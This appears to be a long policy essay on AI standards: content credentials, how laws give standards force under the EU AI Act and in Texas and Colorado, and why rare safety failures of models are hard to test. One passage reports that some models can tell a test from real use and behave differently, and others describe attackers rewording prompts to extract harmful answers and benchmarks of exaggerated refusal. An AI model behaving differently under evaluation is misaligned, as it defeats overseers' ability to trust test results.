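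Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that a user demonstrated that a Nikon Z6 III could sign images fraudulently, and that Nikon suspended the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Tricking a genuine camera into signing was evidently enough, although C2PA says that faking a credential would require breaking modern cryptography. Revoking a certificate penalises a signer only if other people's software detects the revocation, and heise online's *Photo news* reports that some checking sites went on accepting the fraudulent images.

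HEVC avoids this kind of disagreement by requiring every conforming decoder to produce the same output. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that C2PA should likewise aim for conforming validators to agree on whether a credential is valid, provided they use the same version and trust lists. The paper finds only two security claims in the specifications: that validators should detect tampering with the credential, and that they should detect changes to certain parts of the file, though not necessarily all of it.

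### What a valid credential leaves open

A picture can pass a perfect validator and still mislead. A photographer can stage a scene, and the camera will accurately record when the photograph was taken. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) states, "Validated provenance does not prove content is true." It also warns that anyone can paste the credentials logo onto a picture that has no credentials. Similarly, an AI tool can conform fully to the standard while generating instructions for a weapon, as long as it labels them correctly.

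Credentials are also easy to remove. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* points out that a user can strip them before posting a file, and that a platform could discourage this only by treating files without credentials as suspicious. That would require honest people to use credentials almost everywhere. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 pictures, of which 200 come from AI tools that attach credentials, and users strip the credentials from half of those. If only 10% of the 800 real photographs have credentials, 820 pictures arrive without them, and 100 of these, or 12%, are AI-generated. That is lower than the 20% among all the pictures, so a missing credential would make a picture slightly more likely to be real. If 95% of the photographs had credentials, only 140 pictures would lack them, and 71% of those would be AI-generated.

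C2PA addresses lost records by adding an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the content, which software can use to find the record. This should help with accidental losses, such as when a website shrinks a picture, but a determined forger may attack the watermark too. The World Privacy Forum is concerned that treating missing credentials as suspicious may harm people who have good reasons not to use them. C2PA notes that its core format doesn't identify individuals.

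Almost nobody gains from making a video that other people can't play, but someone who wants to deceive can gain from removing a file's content credentials. The need for compatibility can therefore get camera makers and AI companies to support these credentials without getting deceivers to leave them in place.

### Which AI standards resemble codecs

Compatibility gives developers a strong reason to follow standards for exchanging data, but little reason to follow the ones most relevant to dangerous models.

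| Kind of standard | What happens if a company ignores it | Main pressure to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols that connect agents to other software | The connection fails | Compatibility |
| Content credentials | Validators can't read or trust the record | Compatibility and access to certificates |
| Reliability and data protection for agents | The customer often suffers directly | Buyers, and to some extent insurers |
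| Management systems such as ISO/IEC 42001 | The product works as before | Buyers who ask for a certificate |
| Safeguards against serious misuse | The product works as before, and strangers may suffer | Reputation and fear of liability |

The third premise is therefore true of the first two kinds and partly true of agents sold to businesses, where contracts can spread a voluntary scheme widely, as they did with SOC 2. It is weakest for safeguards against serious misuse. A frontier developer that skips them can keep its customers and computing power, and may never hear from the people its model helped to harm. Unless buyers or insurers insist on these safeguards, the law would have to supply most of the missing 0.8.

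## Adoption by reference: how law gives a voluntary standard force

A law, regulation or contract can name a standard instead of setting out its own technical requirements. This is called adoption by reference. Companies that ignore a previously voluntary standard then face some legal risk. How much risk depends on the legal effect that lawmakers give the standard.

| Legal effect | What a company risks by ignoring the standard | Who checks |
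|---|---|---|
| The standard is mandatory | Breaking the law, however safe its product is | A regulator, often with help from test laboratories |
| Following the standard creates a presumption of conformity | Having to show in some other way that it meets the law | The company or an independent body before sale, and public authorities afterwards |
| Following the standard provides a defence | Losing the defence if a case is brought | Usually nobody until a case begins, then the prosecutor and the court |

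### Mandatory standards in the United States

American agencies call their version incorporation by reference. Circular A-119, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Congress gave agencies a similar instruction in a 1995 statute. The circular is addressed to agencies, so a company has to follow a standard only after an agency has named it in a regulation.

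Part 51 of Title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (1 CFR Part 51) sets out the procedure:

1. The agency identifies the standard by title, publisher, date and edition.
2. It summarises the standard in its published notice and explains how the people affected can get a copy. The copy need not be free.
3. The Director of the Federal Register, who publishes federal regulations, approves the incorporation. The standard then has the same force as if the agency had printed it in full.

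The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires full-size baby cribs to meet a standard from ASTM, a private standards body, even if a maker believes its own design is equally safe. ASTM, like ISO and ITU-T, doesn't inspect anyone. The maker must have samples tested at a laboratory the agency accepts and then certify that the crib complies. The agency can seek a recall or a penalty if the crib turns out to be unsafe.

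The Director's approval covers a single edition. If the standards body publishes a stricter edition, the old one normally remains the law until the agency acts. But for cribs and similar products, Congress lets a revised standard take effect after 180 days unless the agency objects. An AI standard would probably need a similar arrangement, because models can gain new abilities faster than an agency amends a regulation.

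Incorporating a standard into law also can't make its requirements stricter. If an agency incorporated ISO/IEC 42001, developers would still choose their own risk limits.

### From a Commission request to a presumption of conformity

The European Union's AI Act gives standards legal force mainly through a presumption. It states its requirements in general terms, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a company follows a harmonised standard, the authorities must presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

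Most of these requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan.

A standard acquires its legal effect in five steps, which the European Commission described in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The request lists the legal requirements that the standards should cover.
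2. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards. Seven Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they neither draft nor vote. Outsiders can comment on a draft during a public enquiry.
3. The Commission reviews the finished standard. Among other things, it asks whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.
4. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference, meaning its number and title, in the EU's Official Journal.
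5. The presumption takes effect. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

When the Commission reviews the standard in step 3, it accepts that companies which follow the standard will meet the law. It doesn't check whether companies follow the standard, and none of the five steps involves looking at a company's AI system.

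A presumption of conformity can lead companies to follow a standard that remains voluntary. Suppose a provider (the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name) would lose 8 per customer if an authority rejected its way of meeting a requirement. Its own method costs 0.7 per customer and has a 10% chance of being rejected. The harmonised standard costs 1 per customer, with a 2% chance that the authority rebuts the presumption. Including the expected loss from rejection, the provider's own method costs 1.5 per customer and the standard costs 1.16, so the standard is cheaper.

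| How many providers the authority examines | Expected cost of the provider's own method | Expected cost of the standard | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.16 = 1.16 | The standard |
| One in ten | 0.7 + 0.08 = 0.78 | 1 + 0.016 = 1.016 | Its own method |

The presumption is therefore worth much less to a company that expects never to be inspected. This calculation leaves out the time that lawyers and engineers save by working from a recognised text, which may be worth a lot even without inspections.

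### Missed deadlines and the first harmonised standard

The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. The Commission revised its request in June 2025 to extend the deadline to August, but they missed that deadline as well.

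The European Commission had anticipated some of the problems. It reports that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, when providers would have had to meet them without any harmonised standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties, partly because of late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Lawmakers adopted it on July 8, and it took effect on July 27, less than a week before the old deadline.

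| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The standards bodies had no power to postpone the act, but their lateness contributed to a delay of 16 months for hiring systems and 12 months for products. A private committee can therefore have some influence over when a public law starts to apply, whether or not its members want a delay.

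The first harmonised standard for the act is EN 18286, on quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on July 30. A company could follow the standard from then on, but it gained no presumption of conformity until October 14. The standard became applicable that day, after the Official Journal published a Commission decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. The other requested standards were still in development in October.

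EN 18286 took about 41 months to go from the first request to the Official Journal, which is quick for a European standard. The Commission puts the average development time at six years and hopes to reduce it to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), but even four years is a long time in AI.

Companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't use it to claim the presumption. The European Commission judged that standard unsuitable for the act's rules on quality management, because the two define "risk" differently and their management systems have different purposes. A company may be able to reuse much of its paperwork, but it still has to meet the European text.

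### When a provider may assess itself

A harmonised standard can also affect who checks a system before it goes on sale. For some systems, the act requires an assessment by a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. Other providers may assess themselves:

- Providers of systems for hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses assess themselves, whether or not they follow a harmonised standard.
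- Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify faces at a distance or claim to recognise emotions, may assess themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute rules, called common specifications. Otherwise they generally need a notified body.
- Makers of products that EU safety law already covers follow the procedure for that product. Some of these laws let a maker assess itself if it applies harmonised standards.

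The EU's Digital Omnibus clarified when manufacturers may assess products containing high-risk AI systems themselves. A toymaker, for example, may normally assess a toy itself if it has followed the toy standards. If the toy contains a high-risk AI system, the toymaker may now do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the act's technical requirements for the system. EN 18286 doesn't cover those requirements, so the toymaker can't assess the toy itself until more standards appear.

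For toys and AI systems that analyze faces, following a standard can mean less independent checking. Lawmakers are relying on the standard in place of some of the notified body's review. That is reasonable if the standard contains clear tests that the maker can run and an authority can repeat. It is riskier if the standard lets the maker decide how much error to accept, because no outsider would review that decision before the product goes on sale.

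### A hiring system that follows EN 18286

Suppose that in January 2028 a company starts selling software that ranks job applicants, and that it has followed EN 18286 in full. The act requires the company to have a quality management system with written procedures for areas such as design, testing, data and incident reports. The authorities must presume that the company meets this requirement as far as the standard covers it. The company must still prove that it meets its other duties under the act.

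| Duty under the AI Act | Does following EN 18286 create a presumption? |
|---|---|
| Have a quality management system | Yes, as far as the standard covers it |
| Identify and reduce the risks of this hiring system | No |
| Use suitable data and examine it for bias | No |
| Keep logs and technical documentation | No |
| Give employers clear instructions and make human oversight possible | No |
| Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No |
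| Assess the system, declare conformity and register it | No, the provider has to carry out these steps |
| Use the system as instructed and tell applicants about it | No, these duties fall on the employer |

The first row overlaps with several of the others, which makes the presumption easy to overestimate. A quality management system must include procedures for managing risks and data. EN 18286 supports a presumption that the company has suitable procedures, but the company might not follow them properly, or might still end up with a biased system if it does.

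Suppose 500 men and 500 women with similar qualifications apply for jobs, and the software shortlists 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The company can show its data procedure, its test plan and the signature of the manager who approved the release. An authority could accept all three and still find that the company failed to examine its data properly for bias. An applicant could also sue the employer under discrimination law, which EN 18286 does not affect.

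The company assesses the software itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. This is a first-party assessment, so no outsider has to examine the software before the first employer buys it. A national authority can investigate later, and the act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. F is therefore large, but p depends on how many systems the authorities examine.

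Whether the high-risk rules apply also depends on the launch date. If the company had put the same software on the market in November 2027, the rules would not apply to it until the company significantly changed the design. According to the European Union, selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A company with an unfinished quality management system therefore has some reason to release its product before the deadline.

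### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Frontier developers have no harmonised standard for their models. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and the strictest apply to the most capable ones. Harmonised standards could also create a presumption of conformity with these rules, but the European Parliament reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. If the Commission requested one in January 2027 and it took as long as EN 18286, the presumption would begin in about June 2030.

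The Commission refers developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. One chapter covers safety and security for the most capable models, and the others cover transparency and copyright.

The Code has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. Developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has judged it adequate. But the European Union says such codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". For that reason, lawmakers removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act and left it to publish an assessment of the code's adequacy.

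Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer's tests for cyberattack risks are too weak. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard that covered those tests, the Office would have to show that the developer still fell short of the law. A developer that has signed the Code can cite its compliance as evidence, and the Office decides how much weight to give it. The difference may be smaller in practice than in law, since the Commission would find it awkward to reject a method it has already called adequate.

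A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has the same legal duties and must show the Commission by some other adequate means that it meets them. This gives other developers a reason to sign, since signing saves them the work of designing and defending their own method. The Code therefore puts some legal pressure on frontier developers, even though they helped to shape it and can leave it.

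### Defences in Texas and Colorado

American states have tried a lighter approach, in which following a recognised framework gives a company a legal defence. No one has to check the company in advance, and it has to prove that it qualifies only if the state takes it to court.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as self-harm or unlawful discrimination. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. After that, a court can impose a penalty of up to $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured.

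The act protects a company that discovers its own violation through a complaint, an adversarial test, or following a state agency's guidelines, whether or not it complies with a risk framework. If the company discovers the violation through an internal review, the act protects it only if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework.

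The defence probably puts little extra pressure on developers. Most of the prohibitions depend on intent, so a careless developer has little to fear from them and little need for a defence. It is also unclear how many of the NIST profile's suggestions a company must follow before it "substantially complies", so a court would have to decide.

Colorado's stricter 2024 AI act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. A company had a defence if it discovered and cured a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and also complied with NIST's risk framework or a comparable one. A certificate of compliance with a framework was therefore not enough on its own. Separately, the act named ISO/IEC 42001 as a benchmark for the risk programmes of companies that use such systems.

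The Colorado legislature postponed the act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and politicians were discussing a rewrite before the new date. The 2024 text therefore shows how such a defence can work, but it may not be what a Colorado court would apply today.

Both states referred to the latest version of a NIST document, whereas a federal agency that incorporates a standard must name one edition. Referring to the latest version keeps the law up to date, but it also lets NIST change a legal defence in Texas without a vote by Texas lawmakers.

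### Who writes the rules, and who may read them

Critics of adoption by reference object that it lets private organisations write public law, largely in closed meetings, and then charge people to read it. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened their case.

In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), an Irish builder sued the supplier of the stone beneath a youth centre in Dublin after the stone swelled and damaged the building. The dispute partly concerned a harmonised standard for such stone. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal, so the court may interpret it. In reaching that decision, the court relied in part on the Commission's control over the process, including "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

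The second judgment concerned public access to standards. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety, and the Commission had refused because of copyright. In March 2024 the court ruled for the groups (C-588/21 P), holding that people's interest in knowing the law outweighed the reasons for refusal. In 2023 an American appeals court had similarly allowed Public.Resource.Org to post standards online that federal regulations incorporate.

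The European Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. By its reasoning, it has had to disclose EN 18286 since October 2026. The Commission does not accept that the ruling covers drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and argues that it must refuse requests for them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

Those interests are real, because national standards bodies sell the documents. Germany's DIN (2026) offered the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. A software company can easily afford that, but a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the provider should have done may not want to pay it. If the full set came to seven standards at that price, it would cost about €1,050. EUbusiness reports that the Commission proposed free access through online repositories in October 2026, but Parliament and the member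 states still have to agree.

Free access to a standard would not reveal who wrote it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the AI committee. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that it did not have the affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another's identity or employer.

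The Commission defends the system mainly by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies will be the main users of the result. It also cites a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. But the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the "independent" experts may include consultants with undisclosed clients.

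Outside groups have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the trade unions' confederation leads the one on inclusiveness. The EU gives these two groups, and two others that represent consumers and the environment, a total of about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover their standards work in every field, not just AI.

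The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of November 25, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), and concluded that the Commission subjects the standards to meaningful review. But she made several suggestions for greater openness, which the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised on November 27. It is uncertain how far the Commission can push the standards bodies to be more open. Anjinho asked earlier in the inquiry whether it has any legal means to require more transparency from them, and in her decision she speaks only of encouraging them.

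The need for expertise is a good reason to have the industry's engineers on the committee, but not to keep their employers secret. The argument from expertise is also weaker than it seems, because the Commission considers its own staff competent to review the finished standards, and people who can judge whether a text is adequate could presumably draft at least parts of one. The act lets the Commission write common specifications when standards are late or deficient, but in its reply to the Ombudsman it said it had no plans to do so.

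Some decisions in an AI standard are also not technical. Engineers are the right people to decide how to measure the gap when a hiring system shortlists 20% of men and 12% of women, but their training doesn't tell them how large a gap the law should allow. If a committee writes a figure into a harmonised standard, every provider that stays within it is presumed to have met the legal requirement.

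## Why safety is harder to test than decoding

A law or contract can require AI developers to keep harmful answers below some limit, but the requirement has little effect if nobody can tell who exceeds it. The fourth premise of the argument from codecs is that people can test conformance to a safety standard well enough for outside pressures to work. Testers of AI models have no list of correct values like the one for HEVC decoders, and a model that passes today may still fail in rare cases, under attack, or after its next update.

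### No agreed correct answer

If somebody asks a chatbot how to open a lock without the key, a good answer would help a burglar as well as a tenant who has lost her key. Reasonable people disagree about whether the chatbot should answer, so a tester has to choose a rule before marking an answer or a refusal as wrong.

Researchers make many such choices when they build a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the quality it claims to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, and gave "harmlessness" as an example. Only 16% of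 the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately.

Benchmarks that mention safety can measure opposite things. According to descriptions collected in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), SORRY-Bench covers refusals of unsafe requests, while XSTest tests for exaggerated caution, such as refusing a harmless request. A model that refused everything would score very well on a test of refusals but very badly on XSTest. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that on R-Judge, which asks models to judge whether an AI agent behaved safely, always answering "unsafe" would beat five of the systems in the audit. The ranking of models also changed with the choice of benchmark.

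Scoring causes further disagreement. Testers often have too many answers to read, so they use another AI model as the judge. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automatic judges using kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The three pairs of judges scored 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) cites research finding that an apologetic or wordy style can affect a judge's verdict.

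But a standard does not need to define safety, just as HEVC's decoder tests do not need to define a good picture. A committee could list specific instructions that a model must never give and publish a scoring rule that two laboratories can apply with the same result. Imperfect judges may be good enough for some of this work, since the three in *RAG-Safety-Bench* showed broadly the same trends when averaged over many answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that researchers can also check whether a benchmark's scores agree with those of benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing and differ from those of benchmarks that measure something else.

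Even a narrow test requires people to agree on what counts as harm. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an automatic grader with two experts on 100 counselling dialogues. The grader caught 91.5% of the dialogues that expert A considered harmful and 94% of those that expert B did. The published figures imply that A called 82 of 91 usable dialogues harmful, while B called only 67 of 90 harmful. A grader that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with A 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the actual grader.

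A narrow test also misses more when it measures safety than when it measures decoding. A decoder that passes its tests does most of what a buyer wants, but a chatbot that never gives the instructions on a committee's list may still cause harm in ways the committee left out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, points out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the actual harm.

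### The rule of three

Suppose that testers do agree on a scoring rule, and that a model passes every test. How often might it still fail?

Let p be the chance that any one answer is a serious failure, and assume that the answers are independent. The chance that n answers are all acceptable is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

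(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

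A model that handles ten thousand test prompts without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If it handles ten million requests a day, that is 3,000 failures a day. The real number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 3,000. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the tester needs three million trials without a failure, and even then the model might fail ten times a day.

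Most public tests are much smaller than that. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, and finds that a clean run still allows a failure rate of 0.57%. Kaur also calculates how often an unsafe model would get a clean result by luck:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
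|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Clean results are even less useful for comparing models. A model that fails once in 1,000 answers has a 59% chance of a clean run on 520 prompts, and one that fails half as often has a 77% chance. A clean run is therefore only weak evidence that a developer has halved the failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem when a model is tested before and after additional training. If both versions give 2,000 clean answers, the tester knows that failures are rare in both but can't tell whether the training made them rarer.

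The prompts also need to be independent, but benchmark writers often produce many from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation among them. If 10,000 prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and the test is equivalent to about 5,260 independent prompts. The limit rises to roughly 0.057%, or 5,700 failures a day.

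Developers don't always publish enough to make this calculation. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were bad. A reader can work out that about 1.2% of prompts produced at least one bad response, but can't work out how often users would encounter one, because that depends on the share of all responses that were bad.

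### How much better sampling helps

Testing is still useful. As Kaur emphasises, a fairly small test can settle questions about frequent harms. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent prompts without a failure. A standard could therefore set a limit of 1% for some kind of harmful answer, and a laboratory could check it in an afternoon.

Rarer failures are harder to find, partly because a model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that models sometimes failed even when the prompt and all the settings stayed the same. A conforming decoder always gives the same output for the same bitstream, so an engineer doesn't need to run each test thousands of times.

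In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Most individual answers may still have been harmless, since one harmful answer in 10,000 was enough for a question to count.

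Brute-force testing takes many samples, so Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut, which is to sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correct for the difference. Suppose the altered version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give it. The original's rate is then 0.01%, and the tester can estimate it without waiting for an event that happens once in 10,000 answers. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's inner workings, so outside testers can use it only if the developer helps them or has published the model.

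Forecasting is another option. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad answer, and extrapolated from the worst ones to a much larger set. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. That is useful for a developer deciding where to look for problems, but it would be awkward for a standard with a limit of one in 100,000, because a model with a forecast of one in 300,000 might be over the limit.

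### Test prompts are not a random sample of use

The rule of three gives a limit only for prompts like those in the test. Suppose a model fails on half the requests in a dialect missing from the test. It can pass ten thousand test prompts, or ten million, without revealing the fault. If 0.1% of ten million daily requests are in that dialect, the model fails 5,000 times a day, which is more than the upper limit of 3,000 that the test seemed to give.

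Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a scale of similarity in wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real requests. This is unsurprising because the benchmarks imitate attacks and most real requests aren't attacks. Kaur points out that the benchmarks might resemble real attacks quite well, but that nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

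A developer can reduce the problem by drawing test prompts from its own records of use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, mention industrial projects with ordinary software in which tests that represented real use gave predictions that later operation confirmed. But a developer can't sample from next year's users, and a model with a new ability will attract requests that nobody sent to the old one.

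### People who search for failures

Attackers look for requests that produce harmful answers, whereas broadcasters have no reason to look for a bitstream that breaks their viewers' televisions. If a question gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, an ordinary user will probably never see it, but somebody who asks 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. An attacker can also change the wording. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Once one attacker finds wording that works, others can copy it, so a failure that was extremely rare in testing may become common within days.

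Testers can also search for failures, and a skilled search may provide far more evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. Suppose a team's campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against a dangerous model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with the acceptable model as with the dangerous one. Three independent failed campaigns make the ratio 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. Kaur, who uses these rates as an illustration, calculates that a fixed benchmark used to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as one failed campaign.

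The 90% and the 10% are hard to know. A team can estimate the 90% by attacking a model it knows to be dangerous, but Kaur says developers almost never report the result of such a trial. If the team would succeed against nearly every model, safe or not, its high success rate looks impressive but is little evidence of whether a model is safe. A campaign of a hundred prompts also counts as only one trial, because each prompt builds on the answers to the earlier ones. And if the team fails, that is poor evidence of whether an attack invented next year would fail too.

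### Changes after the test

A decoder chip can stay the same for as long as the television lasts, but AI developers retrain their models and rewrite the models' instructions, and customers connect the models to new tools.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote that repairing ordinary software may introduce a new fault, and that the only way they could see to rule this out was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A strict tester who had collected three million trials without a failure would have to start again after every update.

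They also warned that a program's reliability in one environment doesn't predict its reliability in another. If a model invents a refund in a chat window, staff can correct the error, but the same model with access to the payment system may send the money.

Developers can repeat the tests after every change. A standard could tie each result to one version of a model, with particular settings and tools, so that the claim lapses when any of these changes. Retesting that often is practical for an automatic test of a few hundred prompts, but much less so for a campaign by human experts, who can't start again after every small update.

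Some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

### Codec tests are incomplete too

The official HEVC tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible bitstreams, and manufacturers use them anyway. Someone who accepts the fourth premise can fairly cite this against anyone who rejects AI tests merely for being incomplete.

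Codec tests can be incomplete without much risk. The standard lists every coding tool, so engineers can at least test each one, and a fault they miss does little more than disrupt someone's viewing. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a model can cause harm. The comparison therefore supports incomplete tests much better for failures that customers notice and can put right, such as an invented refund policy, than for serious misuse.

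### What testers can check directly

Some safety requirements concern the ordinary software and office procedures around a model, where a tester can often say exactly what should happen:

- Logging. The tester sends 1,000 marked requests and looks for them in the log. If all of them are there, the rule of three limits the share of missing entries to about 0.3%. Comparing the number of requests on customers' bills with the number in the log can check the total as well.
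- Access control. The tester tries to use a restricted function from an account without permission, and reads the list of accounts that have permission.
- Incident reporting. The tester stages an incident and times how long the report takes to reach the right office. Old complaints may reveal incidents that staff failed to report, though not those that nobody noticed.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a design has a certain property. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that produces an output only if two separate modules agree. An AI agent's payment system could similarly block any payment over €1,000 that a manager hasn't approved. The proof would be about the payment software, so it would hold whatever the model did. Johnson and Butler caution in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are feasible only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. A proof also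 applies to a description of the system, which Littlewood and Strigini warn may differ from the real one.

Passing these checks doesn't make a model safe, and a developer could keep a perfect log of thousands of harmful answers. But limits on payments and access can reduce the damage, and a good log helps investigators find out what went wrong. A standard of such requirements would be testable much as HEVC is.

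### How aviation certifies software

Aviation faced the problem of rare failures decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it fails on average once in about ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

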